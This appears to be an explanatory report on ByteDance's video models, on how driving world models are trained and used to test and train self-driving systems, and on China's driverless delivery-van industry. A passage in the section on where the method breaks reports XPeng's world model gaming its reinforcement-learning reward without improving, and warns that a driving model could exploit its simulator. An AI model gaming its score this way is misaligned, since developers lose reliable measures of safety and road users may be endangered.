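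By early December 2026 ByteDance still had not released it. On 2 December the company launched Seedance Space, a model with a similar name but a different purpose. It turns prompts or captured surroundings into stereoscopic video that fills a 180-degree field of view, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s PICO launches Space Pro headset with separate computing unit* (2026). The model generates one picture for each eye, which gives the scene depth. Viewers can look around inside the scene, but the video is finished before they put the headset on.

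Seedance Space is based on Seedance 2.5. ByteDance says it can make a 20-minute film at a fifteenth of the cost of conventional shooting and computer graphics, and in a fifth of the time (Li Yutong (2026), in *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space*). These figures do not measure whether the model can predict the effect of an action.

The same launch included a feature that generates small 3D games and applications from a sentence, which is easily confused with a world model. Pico worked closely with Seed to develop it, according to Zhidongxi's *13499元！字节“豆包头显”炸场* (2026). The feature uses "vibe coding", in which an AI model writes program code from a description in everyday language. The code then runs the game, so the AI doesn't have to predict each new frame.

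The headset, the Pico Space Pro, was originally due on 2 September. In August Pico postponed it to the last quarter of the year, saying it had found an exciting opportunity to improve the software. A day after the launch, Zimubang's *15999的新PICO，装得下字节的新“世界”吗？* (2026) was still describing the real-time model from media reports, although observers could reasonably have expected that model to be the software improvement. The article called world models a distant direction among ByteDance's many AI plans.

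At the launch, Pico said that AIVA, the car brand that Volcano Engine works with, uses the headset to review its car designs and that this has made the reviews 50% more efficient, according to Leiphone's *PICO Space Pro 正式发布，分体式架构赋能全新空间智能体验*. This use of virtual reality plays no part in driving the cars.

Wu's deadline for a rival to Genie 3 is the end of December. ByteDance reportedly plans to release Seedance 3.0 late that month (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December*, 2026). 36Kr reported earlier that Seed was exploring ways for users to change a Seedance video while the model is generating it. If the new version can do that, ByteDance may count it towards the target, but a longer or sharper video alone would not be enough.

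### Whether video models learn physics

A model can produce convincing pictures of a road without having learned how cars move. A car braking firmly from 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 14 metres. On a slippery road, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 24. Most viewers would accept a video of either stop in any weather, but driving software that learned from a video showing the shorter stop on a slippery road would leave about ten metres too little room to brake.

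ByteDance researchers, including Kang and Yue, studied this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They trained video models on simple animations of balls rolling at a steady speed, colliding or flying through the air. A simulator had produced the animations from the laws of mechanics, so the researchers knew exactly where each ball should go. They gave the models the first few frames, let them generate the rest, and measured how much the balls' speeds differed from the correct ones.

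The models did very well when the balls' speeds and sizes were within the range used in training, and they improved with more data and more parameters. When either was outside that range, the errors were far larger, and neither more data nor a bigger model fixed them. The models seemed to be copying the most similar training example. Colour mattered most for similarity, followed by size, then speed, then shape. A model might therefore turn a ball into a square if all the training objects of that colour had been squares.

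The researchers got more encouraging results in a third experiment, which tested scenes that combined familiar objects in new ways. When they raised the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60, the share of generated videos that broke the laws of physics fell from 67% to 10%.

The study's models were small and trained on cartoons, while today's video generators are vastly larger and learn from real footage, so the study doesn't show what Seedance 2.5 has learned. But its distinction between new combinations and new extremes is still useful for driving. A cyclist in fog is a new combination, and a model trained on enough video will have seen cyclists and fog separately, so ByteDance's huge stock of footage ought to help. A lorry skidding at a speed found nowhere in the training data is a new extreme. Developers most want a simulator for dangerous cases, which are where the 2024 models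 failed and real footage is scarcest.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. In July 2026, the S-Lab at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published Apple-π, a test that scores video models on the laws of physics. The best model scored only 0.473, Li Yutong reported. The researchers concluded that the models rely mainly on matching surface patterns and haven't developed a stable representation of a scene's physical state. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on July 31, so they probably didn't test it, and a newer model may well do better.

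Generated video can still be useful for driving despite a low score. It can help train software to recognise pedestrians if they look realistic, and a small error in how they walk will do little harm. Errors matter more when a developer relies on the video to show what would have happened if the car had braked half a second earlier. That use requires comparing the model's predictions with measurements from real vehicles, and Seed has published no such comparison for Seedance.

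## How world models are used to train and test driving systems

Several car and self-driving companies have published world models for driving, but Seed has not. The companies' papers show what these models do and how much they differ from ByteDance's existing video and robot models.

### The basic formula

A driving world model estimates what a car's cameras will see next if the car follows a given plan. *X-World* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, states this as a probability. In shortened notation:

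p(F | P, A, C)

- F is the future: the frames that all the car's cameras will record over the next few seconds.
- P is the past: the frames they have just recorded.
- A is the planned actions. In X-World these are the car's speed, the curvature of its path, and the roll and pitch of its body at each moment.
- C is a set of optional conditions, such as the positions of other road users, the lane lines or a text description of the weather.

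The vertical bar means "given", and p is a probability distribution. The same past and plan can lead to different futures. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out. Each run of the model samples one of these possible futures.

The model can learn this from logged driving alone. One of XPeng's clips lasts 10 seconds and holds video from seven cameras at 12 frames a second, or 840 images, along with a record of how the car moved. The opening frames serve as P, the later frames as F, and the record of the car's movement as A. Nobody has to label the clip with the right answer, because the recording already shows what happened next.

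The training method resembles that of other video generators. The developers mix the real future with random noise:

mixture = (1 − s) × real future + s × noise

Here, s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of noise. The network receives the mixture together with P, A and C, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the real future. Training reduces its squared error. To generate a new future, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by past frames and actions.

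*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model from Wayve, a British self-driving company. The model has 8.4 billion parameters. Wayve trained it on about 25 million two-second recordings, or almost 14,000 hours of driving, from Britain, the United States and Germany.

A driving world model differs from an ordinary video generator because it takes the car's actions as input. Without them, a model produces a future typical of what drivers did in similar scenes. If most of them braked, the video will usually show the car braking, and a developer can't see what would have happened if it had swerved.

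In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to give a driving model the car's actions while it learns to predict video. They tested it on NAVSIM, which scores driving plans out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The model scored 80.7 without video prediction training, 84.1 after learning to predict frames from earlier frames alone, and 85.6 when it was also given the actions. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to predict video, even without the actions. The experiment measured how well the model drove after training, but not whether its "what if" videos were correct.

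X-World can also generate a scene from actions and conditions alone, without any past frames. XPeng's team calls this mode useful but "not formally a world model", because it doesn't start from an observed state.

### Making rare scenes for training

Most driving is uneventful. In XPeng's data, 74.8% is normal driving and 21.0% is standing still, leaving about 4% for everything else, such as hard acceleration. To get more examples of the rare cases, a company can generate them or wait for its cars to encounter them.

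GAIA-2 can add some noise to a real clip and then remove it under new conditions, which turns a sunny drive into the same drive at sunset or in snow. It can also insert a vehicle into a chosen part of the picture. Developers can give it an unsafe action, such as steering into oncoming traffic, and it generates the consequences. Waymo (2026), the American robotaxi company, has shown scenes that its cars may never meet, including a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. Its model generates both camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured by laser.

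A generated scene is only good training data if it comes with the right driving response. When developers change the weather in a clip, the recorded steering still fits, although a careful driver would have braked earlier on snow. If they insert a cyclist, a car that repeats the recorded driver's actions may hit the cyclist. Someone then has to supply a better response, or the driving system has to find one by trial and error.

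World models can also add missing camera views or lidar to other people's footage. *X-World 1.6* (2026), XPeng's report on the newest version, describes turning dashcam videos from the internet into synchronised seven-camera clips for training. Waymo converts dashcam and phone videos into simulations with lidar. This is relevant to ByteDance because Douyin holds so much dashcam video. But XPeng's model learned to fill in the other views from XPeng's own seven-camera recordings, and ByteDance would need similar recordings to do the same. The completed clips also follow the original video from start to finish, so they cannot show what would have happened after a different manoeuvre.

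### Closed-loop tests and practice

In an open-loop test, developers show a driving system a recorded trip and compare its plan with what the human driver did. The plan does not affect the next image, so a slight steering error has little effect on the result. On a real road, the same error would put the car off its line, with a less familiar view that the system may handle worse. *ZYT-World* (2026), a paper on a driving simulator, criticizes open-loop scores for missing errors that build up through interaction. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between offline and closed-loop results for driving models that generate their plans by diffusion and similar methods.

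A world model can close the loop. *HelloWorld* (2026) does so with Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia:

1. Alpamayo looks at the current camera views and plans a path for the next short interval.
2. The simulator moves the car along that path.
3. HelloWorld generates what the cameras would see on the way.
4. Alpamayo receives the new views and plans again.

The main alternative is to reconstruct a recorded street in 3D and render it from new positions. This is accurate near the original route, but Waymo says the images break down when the simulated car strays too far from it, because the cameras never recorded those areas. A generative model fills in the missing parts.

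XPeng gives two examples. In the first, developers took a recording of a car waiting behind another car that turned out to be parked, and used X-World to test whether a newer driving model would go around it safely. In the second, they took an ordinary straight drive and added a cyclist who darts out from behind a car. The driving model stopped in time.

Such tests are useful only if a system that does badly in the simulator also does badly on the road. The most direct evidence comes from *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), by Xiaomi's world model team. The team compared dangerous lane changes and late braking for six versions of its driving model, in the simulator and in real cars. The versions ranked in the same order in both settings, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in absolute value. These correlations are high, but with only six versions, the true value of the first could be anywhere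 from about 0.2 to 0.99 by a standard calculation. Xiaomi therefore has good reason to use the simulator to choose which version to try next, but much less reason to replace road tests with it.

XPeng gave its driving model real and generated video of the same situations and compared where the planned paths ended. The average distance between the endpoints was 20.9% smaller with X-World 1.6 than with the first version. Reviewers also judged how well each version reproduced known driving failures. The new version did better in 19% of cases, about as well in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. These figures show progress between versions, but XPeng did not publish the average distance itself or the share of failures that the simulator reproduces.

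The same loop can be used for reinforcement learning, in which a driving model tries actions and learns from a score. Xiaomi's score rewards progress and staying on the drivable surface. It penalises collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable movements and a short time to collision (the time until contact if nobody changes course). The time-to-collision penalty begins below 3 seconds and reaches its maximum at 1.5 seconds.

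After this practice, Xiaomi's driving model collided in 4 of 1,000 test scenes (0.4%), compared with 12 (1.2%) for the best existing model Xiaomi tested. The two models made almost the same progress. In one scene, another car was merging at a junction. The trained model slowed down 4 seconds before the car reached the danger zone, while the older model braked late and hit it. Xiaomi built the test scenes with its own world model, so some of the gain may come from the driving model adapting to the simulator.

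There is less evidence from real roads. XPeng says its road testers noticed better driving after training with X-World 1.6, but gives no measurements. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes driving models for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Its developers trained the models in simulators, one of which was a world model, and report that the models can assist real driving. The work covered only steering and left speed control for later, but it shows that skills learned in generated video can carry over to a real car, at least at level 2.

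Practice in a simulator that generates camera images takes a lot of computing. *OPTED* (2026) attributes this to the very large number of attempts that reinforcement learning needs and the new images required at every step. XPeng's server, which has four AI chips, generates about 1.3 sets of seven-camera images a second. At 12 sets for each second of driving, an hour of simulated driving would take the server more than nine hours. The simulator in *RAD-2* (2026) doesn't generate images. It shifts a compact overhead map of the scene as the car moves, which takes much less computing but cannot test whether the cameras would have spotted a cyclist.

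### Prediction inside the driving model

A driving model can also improve by learning to predict the future. Li and colleagues, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the car technology company Yinwang, noted that VLA models have billions of parameters and take in detailed images, but usually learn only from a handful of points that mark where a human driver went. They therefore trained their model to predict the camera image as well, which gives it far more to learn from in every frame.

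The tests used up to 70 million frames of company driving data. At that size, one version's average error in predicting the car's path over three seconds fell from 1.48 to 1.06 metres, and its collision rate fell by about a fifth. A second version's path predictions improved by only 3.7%, though its collision rate fell by 16%. At 700,000 frames the results were mixed, and each version got worse on one of the two measures. The test set had only 100 scenarios, all difficult. The method seems to help most when a company already has a lot of driving data, which puts a newcomer without any at a disadvantage.

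The model normally skips image prediction while driving. The predictions are used to train the model, and generating images on the road would slow the car's reactions.

Other designs keep predicting during the drive and use the predictions to compare manoeuvres. In a made-up example, a delivery van is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) when a scooter cuts in 10 metres ahead at 6 metres per second. If the van does nothing, it will hit the scooter in 2.5 seconds. The van can brake at 4 metres per second squared, or swerve into the left lane and keep its speed.

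The world model generates 100 futures for each choice. When the van brakes, it takes one second to slow to the scooter's speed, and the gap shrinks from 10 metres to 8. In a few futures the rider also brakes hard and stops within 3 metres, which leaves the van 13 metres to stop from where it began braking. It needs 12.5, so it stops half a metre from the scooter. When the van swerves, it always misses the scooter, but a car coming up quickly in the left lane hits the van in 2 of the 100 futures.

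A cost function turns these outcomes into a single number. This one adds 1,000 points times the share of futures with a collision, 2 points for each second lost, and 1 point for each metre per second squared of the strongest acceleration.

| Cost | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 of 100 futures: 0 points | 2 of 100 futures: 20 points |
| Average time lost | 3 seconds: 6 points | None: 0 points |
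| Strongest acceleration | 4 m/s²: 4 points | 3 m/s²: 3 points |
| **Total** | **10 points** | **23 points** |

The van brakes. If the left lane had been empty, swerving would have had a penalty of 3 points, and the van would have swerved. It would also have swerved if the world model had wrongly predicted that the driver behind always brakes in time. The choice is therefore only as reliable as the model's predictions of rare collisions, and a sample of 100 futures could easily miss a danger that occurs once in a thousand.

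Onboard systems work with compressed predictions because a car doesn't have time to generate 200 videos before it reacts. In one of Xiaomi's designs, the world model turns recent frames into a compact description of the scene and how it is likely to develop. A planner uses this description to propose a fixed number of four-second paths. Another component scores the paths for safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

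Adding the world model raised Xiaomi's NAVSIM score from 94.9 to 95.3, although the time-to-collision component fell slightly. By Li and colleagues' figures, human drivers score 94.8 on this benchmark, which leaves little room for any method to stand out. NAVSIM also replays recorded traffic that does not react to the car. Xiaomi's small gain does not settle whether realistic generated images improve planning much or mainly provide extra data, which *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats as an open question.

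### The dispute between VLA models and world models

In 2025 Chinese driving companies argued over whether VLA models or world models were the better approach, according to 36Kr. A VLA model chooses the car's actions and a world model predicts their results, so a company could use both, as Li and colleagues had done by October 2025.

The companies disagreed more seriously about language. Many VLA models start from a model trained on text and images from the internet, which may help a car interpret an unusual sign or follow a spoken instruction. But a car that has to describe the scene in words and then reason from that description loses time and may lose details such as exact distances. Li and colleagues also found that a large VLA model that learned only from drivers' actions could do worse than a much smaller specialised model.

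36Kr reported that by 2026 Geely, Momenta, Xiaomi, QCraft and others favored world models, and that some companies using vision-language-action (VLA) models had moved closer to that approach. XPeng released VLA 2.0, a version of its driving model that no longer converts visual input into language first. 36Kr considered this design close to a world model.

XPeng's own papers describe a clearer division between VLA 2.0, which drives the car, and X-World, a separate model used to test VLA 2.0, train it through simulated driving and generate extra training data. Removing language from VLA 2.0 doesn't make it a world model, because a system can convert images directly into steering without predicting future images.

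Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker, seems to have combined the two more closely in MindVLA-o1, which it presented at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026. According to 36Kr, the model still follows language instructions, and it has one component that represents the scene in three dimensions and another that predicts how traffic will develop. The second component makes its predictions in a compressed form inside the driving model, much as Xiaomi's planner does.

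36Kr called this a consensus on world models and saw it as an opening for ByteDance. "Consensus" is fair if it means that most leading companies now use a world model somewhere in their work. But a good world model does not give a company most of a driving system. XPeng would still need VLA 2.0 to drive its cars even if it had a better simulator.

### Where the method breaks

Driving simulations drift over time, as Genie's scenes do, and in a closed loop the driving model reacts to the simulation's mistakes. If a generated lane line bends slightly, the car may follow it. *HorizonDrive* (2026) describes how the world model's and driving model's errors compound, though its own simulations kept the road and traffic coherent over long runs.

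In Xiaomi's tests, generated images differed more from real ones when the clips were longer. Xiaomi measured the difference with FID, where a lower score is better. With six cameras, FID rose from 19.6 for clips of 21 frames to 58.9 for clips of 211 frames. With one camera, it rose from 12.1 to 25.6.

Developers reduce this drift by training the model on its own imperfect output, so that it learns to recover. X-World 1.6 can generate video for more than 30 seconds, though XPeng warns that a model that can produce long videos won't necessarily remember what it showed earlier. If a lorry hides a shopfront for a while, the model may show a different shopfront when the view clears. That would hardly affect a test of emergency braking, but it would matter more for a delivery van that has to find its way back to the same gate.

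X-World generates the parts of a scene that the recording doesn't show, such as the far side of a parked bus, based on what its training makes likely. It can therefore add a pedestrian who wasn't there, which could make a good driving system fail a test, or leave out one who was, which could let a bad system pass.

Actions can also make a model invent things. Russell and colleagues gave GAIA-2 a speed profile that slowed to a stop, without any starting images, and it generated a London taxi ahead of the car. That is reasonable, because drivers in the recordings usually stop for a reason. In a simulator, though, it could be a fault, because braking shouldn't make a taxi appear. A model trained on careful drivers may treat every hard brake as a sign of danger ahead. Real starting images limit the problem by showing that the road is clear, but the model could still add a hazard that was hidden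 from view.

Many simulators avoid part of this risk by setting the movements of other road users in advance. The developers or a separate traffic program decide where each vehicle goes, and the world model draws the result. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator with separate services for traffic and physics. Setting movements in advance makes tests repeatable, but the realism of the traffic then depends on the other program. A scooter that moves in a way no rider would is of little use in a test, even if its image is perfect.

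When two cameras see the same cyclist, their lines of sight should meet at one point. XPeng tracked objects through videos generated by X-World and found that these lines missed each other by about 18 centimetres on average in the first version and 17 centimetres in the best variants of version 1.6. This gap hardly matters for a lorry 50 metres ahead, but it could affect whether a van appears to fit between two parked cars.

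Simulated lidar data can also disagree with the simulated camera images. If the image shows a wall 12 metres away and the lidar data put it at 14, a driving system that combines them gets conflicting inputs that would be rare on a real street. Waymo's announcement shows matching camera and lidar scenes but includes no measurement of how well they agree.

Simulated crashes look less reliable. Ordinary recordings contain few collisions, so Xiaomi added about 78,000 clips of crashes and other extreme events to 5.4 million driving samples. Most came from video generators or simulators, including game engines, and about 12,000 came from public footage. Game engines follow the laws of motion well but cover few kinds of scene. Video generators offer more variety, but Xiaomi had to check its prompts for plausible braking distances and have people review the clips.

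Xiaomi then left these clips out of the last stage of training, which produced the version used as a simulator. The crash videos in its paper come from an earlier stage, so they don't show how well the simulator handles a collision.

For many tests, the weakness is less serious than it sounds. Xiaomi's simulator detects collisions by checking whether the outlines of two objects overlap on a map, so it doesn't need a convincing picture of the impact. The last second or two before contact does have to be right, and GAIA-2 may be biased there. When Wayve steered the simulated car into oncoming traffic, the other car swerved to avoid it. Real drivers often do that, but they sometimes fail, and a model trained on few failures may generate too few.

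Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. XPeng ran into this while using it to improve its world model, X-World. It rewarded X-World for videos in which the car's movement matched the requested action, and the model learned to raise that score without improving. Adding a second reward for realistic images made the training more stable. A driving model could likewise exploit its simulator, for example by learning that generated cars always give way. This risk alone makes checks on real vehicles necessary.

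### From a general world model to a driving one

Most of these companies built on existing work. Several took a model trained on general images or video and trained it further on driving.

| Model | Starting point | What it sees or generates |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's world model | Genie 3, Google's general world model | Cameras and lidar |
| *X-World* | WAN 2.2, an open video generator | Seven cameras |
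| DriveVLA-W0 | General models for images and text | One front camera |
| *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* | General, driving and robot video, trained together | One to seven cameras |
| GAIA-2 | Wayve's own driving video | Up to five cameras |

Waymo says a general model is a good starting point because a model trained only on a company's own recordings learns only about what its cars have encountered. Genie 3 had already learned what elephants and tornadoes look like from a huge variety of video. Seed's video models could give ByteDance the same kind of advantage.

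General video generators would still need retraining, mainly so that they can follow a prescribed camera path through a scene. On a benchmark of driving videos, Xiaomi's model scored 78.0 for overall quality and HunyuanVideo 1.5, a general video generator, scored 77.4. For accuracy in following a camera path, Xiaomi's model scored 86.4 and HunyuanVideo scored 40.2. DreamXWorld, a general world model that people can move around in, scored 81.2 on the same measure. A model can therefore learn to follow movements without being built for driving, but it has to be trained to do so.

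The model must also respond precisely to speed and steering, so the retraining needs vehicle logs as well as video. It must also render the same moment from each camera's position on the vehicle.

Traffic has small details that matter in driving but that general models can ignore. To save computing, X-World's video compressor packs four frames into one unit. A traffic light may change from green to red within those frames, and averaging them would blur the two colors. In a driving test, that could affect whether the car is recorded as running a red light. XPeng therefore added a separate part to the model that tracks each light frame by frame.

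An industry source quoted by 36Kr said that the general world model ByteDance is building differs from a driving one in many technical details, and that specialised models capture how traffic moves in more depth. But the source thought ByteDance had enough computing power to retrain a model for driving if it could get enough traffic data. Published work supports this view of retraining. XPeng and Waymo have shown that it works, and both had large collections of recordings from their own vehicles to train on.

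The recordings also have to suit the vehicle. Wayve collected its data with three types of car and two types of van, and changed the camera positions over the years, so GAIA-2 can simulate different camera arrangements. A small delivery vehicle has lower cameras, moves more slowly and in some cities must keep to the bicycle lane. Recordings from passenger cars would show bicycle lanes mostly from the side, so a model trained on them would have few examples of how cyclists behave around a slow van travelling among them.

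## How driverless delivery vehicles work and who runs them in China

More than 55,000 driverless delivery vehicles were working in China by mid-2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to a logistics federation survey cited in Economic Daily's *无人配送车驶入规模化路口* (2026). About 60% of them do work that people used to do on the last leg of a delivery, typically moving parcels from a courier company's depot to a collection point or a waiting courier. Any newcomer would compete with vehicles that cost users about 2,500 yuan a month.

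### Inside a Neolix X6

Neolix, a Beijing company founded in 2018, sells the X6, an electric van with no driver's cab and 6 cubic metres of cargo space. The van relies mainly on cameras and has one lidar, a sensor that measures distance directly and works in the dark. Neolix cut back to one lidar per vehicle in 2021, when competitors were fitting several expensive ones, according to 数智研究社's *近27亿！新石器拿下2026自动驾驶最大融资，冲刺全面盈利* (2026). Cameras can detect whether a traffic light is red, which lidar can't, but the software has to estimate distances from their images. Using one lidar saves money but leaves less backup if a camera gets dirty.

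An onboard computer turns the sensor data into movement. In the traditional design, it does this in four steps:

- **Perception** finds and labels what is around the van, such as a scooter 12 metres ahead moving at 5 metres per second.
- **Prediction** estimates where the scooter will go next.
- **Planning** chooses the van's path and speed.
- **Control** sets the steering, motor and brakes, and corrects them if the van strays from the planned path.

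The computer repeats these steps many times a second, because a van at 30 kilometres an hour moves 83 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Rino.ai, a smaller competitor, still lists perception separately from prediction and planning on its website, *Autonomous Delivery Vehicles*. Neolix uses what it calls a vision-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images into driving actions. It resembles a VLA model without the language. A single network can use details that a list of labelled objects would leave out, but after a crash, engineers will find it harder to tell whether the van failed to detect a scooter or detected it and misjudged its path.

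Neolix says its vans use live perception and positioning instead of high-definition maps, according to EVMagz's *Neolix Expands Autonomous Logistics Offering with Robovan Portfolio and AI Fleet Platform*. Bai's *九识智能宣布L4级自动驾驶无图方案规模化量产* (2026) reports that Zelos, Neolix's largest competitor, announced in July 2026 that it was the first company in the world to mass-produce a level 4 system that works without these maps. 数智研究社 credits Neolix with doing so first.

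In Juye, a rural county in Shandong province, workers survey and map every route in advance, and have to do it again when a customer adds a stop or a village rebuilds its road, according to Sun Shuaijun, who provides services for the vans there. Qilu Evening News's *不光能送快递，县乡干洗店、回收站都用上了无人配送车* found that "mapless" driving worked only on regular city main roads. The companies' claims may be true of their newest software in cities, but rural customers still have to wait for their routes to be surveyed.

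Xinhua's Korean-language service followed a delivery in Qingdao in June 2026. A van left an SF Express depot, and a courier working 4 kilometres away got a phone alert that it was coming. Neolix's vans there carry up to a tonne, reach 45 kilometres an hour and travel up to 200 kilometres on a charge. People still load and unload them and hand over the goods. CCTV News's *技术、法规、安全同步发力* (2026) mentions trials in which vans load and unload themselves and robot dogs carry parcels the rest of the way.

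A national standard that took effect in July 2026 requires operators to have staff monitoring the vans remotely. If something goes wrong, the system must raise an alarm within 5 seconds and bring the van to a safe stop at the roadside within 10, according to *全国首部无人车“交规”实施，淘汰赛开始* (2026), an essay from a courier-industry account. A van travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in 10 seconds, and a person who has just heard an alarm needs time to understand the scene, so the van has to be able to stop by itself. Remote staff are more useful afterwards, when they can look through its cameras and steer it around an obstacle.

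If a van blocks a road and its operator hasn't noticed, a passer-by calls the police, who phone the operator to have it driven away remotely. If that takes too long, the police have it towed. Shenzhen expects operators' staff to reach the scene within 15 minutes, but clearing a badly parked van often takes tens of minutes, according to Zhang Zhifeng's *节约成本数百万，无人车带来的麻烦谁买单？* (2026).

### Why goods are easier than passengers

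The biggest advantage of a delivery van is that it can drive slowly. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

Here, v is the speed in metres per second, t is the time before the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration. The table uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 5 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
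|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 3 m | 3 m | 6 m |
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 7 m | 11 m |
| 40 km/h | 6 m | 12 m | 18 m |
| 80 km/h | 11 m | 49 m | 60 m |

Doubling the speed from 40 to 80 kilometres an hour more than triples the stopping distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. To stop in time at 80, the van would have to recognise a person 60 metres away, where they take up only a small part of the camera image. At 40, it would only have to recognise them from 18 metres away, so cheaper sensors may be good enough. A slower van also does less damage if it fails to stop.

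Fixed routes help too. An industry veteran told Chinese media that most delivery vans travel between the same few points and rarely stop on the way, while a robotaxi has to go where its passenger asks and find somewhere to pull over. The delivery van's operator can test the whole route beforehand and avoid difficult junctions.

The van carries no passengers who could be hurt by hard braking or complain about a two-minute wait behind a parked lorry. It can also work at night, when the roads are emptier. Neolix has opened 437 night routes in Shenzhen, and 数智研究社 reports that night work cuts the company's operating costs by a further 30%.

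But a slow van often shares side roads and bicycle lanes with cyclists and pedestrians, who change direction suddenly and have no protection in a crash. There is also nobody inside to move the van when it gets stuck. Delivering goods is an easier start mainly because the van has more time to react and can stop whenever the safe move is unclear.

### How much driving shows that a van is safe

A van that has driven 1,000 kilometres without a crash may be safe or may have been lucky. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none over a distance d is e^(−rate × d). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below some limit, a company has to drive until that chance, calculated at the limit, falls to 5%. Solving for the distance gives:

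distance without a failure = −ln(1 − confidence) / failure rate

In July 2026 Shenzhen's driverless vans had 0.35 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, according to the city's industry association. To show with 95% confidence that its crash rate was lower, a new operator would need to drive about 86,000 kilometres without a crash, or about 136,000 kilometres with one crash.

Neolix's 30,000 vans together cover more than a million kilometres a day, or about 33 kilometres each. At that pace, a small fleet of 100 vans would drive 86,000 kilometres in 26 days.

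Deaths are much rarer, so showing that their rate is below a given limit takes far more driving. If the limit is one death per 100 million kilometres, the formula requires 300 million kilometres without a death. Neolix's whole fleet would take about ten months to drive that far, and 100 vans would take nearly 250 years. Even Neolix would probably update its software in that time, and it would then have to argue that the earlier distance still counted. Distance driven on quiet routes is also weak evidence of safety on busy ones.

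Shenzhen's rate is uncertain because it corresponds to only about seven crashes in the just over 200,000 kilometres the vans drove that month. The long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.72 crashes per 10,000 kilometres.

Zhang compares it with 1.5 to 2 accidents per 10,000 kilometres for ordinary cars in Chinese cities, but names no source. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 kilometres a year would average 1.5 to 2 accidents a year, which is hard to believe unless the number includes every minor scrape. Zhang also warns that the comparison is unfair because the vans drive slowly and avoid fast roads.

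Simulation can partly make up for limited road mileage. Cao Xudong, who runs the driving-technology company Momenta, told CCTV News that some situations come up only once in 100,000 or a million kilometres, so road tests can hardly show whether new software handles them better. Momenta collects such situations from customers' cars and replays them in a world model to help compare versions of its software.

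Such replays are a poor way to measure how often a van will crash, so simulated kilometres can't simply replace real ones in the formula. In a made-up example, a cyclist swerves in front of the van once every 100,000 kilometres, and the van hits the cyclist in 1 of 50 simulated attempts, which gives one collision every 5 million kilometres. If the simulated cyclists are too careful and the true share is 1 in 10, there will be one collision every million kilometres. Only real driving can show how often cyclists swerve and whether simulated cyclists behave like real ones. The calculation also leaves out any danger that nobody thought to simulate.

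### What a van costs and saves

*Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* (Browning, 2026) quotes Neolix's executive president, Will Zhao: "This is a labour story before it's a technology story." Neolix said in 2025 that it could build a van for less than 100,000 yuan, down from an estimated 300,000 to 500,000 in 2021. In Juye, the Neolix 6 sells for 125,000 yuan, or 2,600 yuan a month for 48 months without interest. The monthly plan includes five years of maintenance and insurance.

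Economic Daily puts the average cost of a van at about 2,500 yuan a month over three years, compared with 7,000 to 9,000 for a courier in China's biggest cities. It estimates that the vans save more than 2 billion yuan a year in labour costs. That figure is plausible if each of the 33,000 vans used for last-leg deliveries replaces a courier entirely. This assumption is probably too generous, since someone still has to load the van and meet it at the other end.

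The cost per parcel depends on how full the vans are. Several figures are in circulation:

- KrASIA's *Zelos achieves RMB 10 billion valuation after new fundraise* reports a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 yuan for courier businesses using Zelos vans.
- 数智研究社 reports that a Neolix customer pays 0.083 yuan, which is 0.09 less than with a human driver.
- NetEase Tech mentions 0.04 yuan without saying who achieved it.

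A van that costs 2,500 yuan a month has to carry 30,000 parcels a month, or about 1,000 a day, to bring the cost down to 0.083 yuan per parcel. With fewer than about 480 a day, it would cost more per parcel than the human driver it replaced. A busy city depot can easily fill a van, but a village route may not, which is one reason companies want to use one van for several customers. Lian Chaochun of the vehicle maker SAIC Maxus suggests carrying JD's online orders by day and SF Express's parcels by night.

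Shenzhen's industry association estimated that 3.17 million deliveries in July 2026 saved 3.1 million yuan, or about 1 yuan each. That is roughly ten times what the van companies' customers reported saving per parcel. The association was probably counting more expensive deliveries than the short trip from a depot to a collection point.

Vans are now cheap, but their makers' profits are still at risk. New competitors have pushed some bids below 2,000 yuan a month, less than it costs to run a van, according to Yicai Global's *Price War Endangers Earnings at China’s Driverless Delivery Vehicle Makers*. Neolix's gross margin is about 25% on van sales and about 60% on fees charged per delivery or kilometre, 数智研究社 reports. A price war over monthly fees would therefore hit the higher-margin part of the business.

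### The companies

Zelos (53%) and Neolix (36%) together had 89% of the Chinese market at the end of March 2026, when the country had about 47,000 driverless vans. The newer figures in the table come from the companies, as reported by Liu Xi (2026) in *九识AI运力服务规模持续扩大，预计2027年初ARR有望突破1亿美元*, by Browning, and in Yicai Global's *China's Rino.ai Secures USD100 Million in Series C Funding*.

| Company | Vehicles | Cities | Recent funding | Source |
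|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelos | Driving system in over 40,000 (December 2026), including over 5,000 in its own delivery service | 50 for the delivery service | Over $300 million (February 2026) | Liu Xi; Browning for funding |
| Neolix | Over 30,000 (October 2026) | Over 320, in more than 20 countries and regions | Nearly $400 million (October 2026) | Browning |
| Rino.ai | Over 5,000 delivered (October 2026) | Over 200 in China | $100 million in two rounds (May and October 2026) | Yicai Global |

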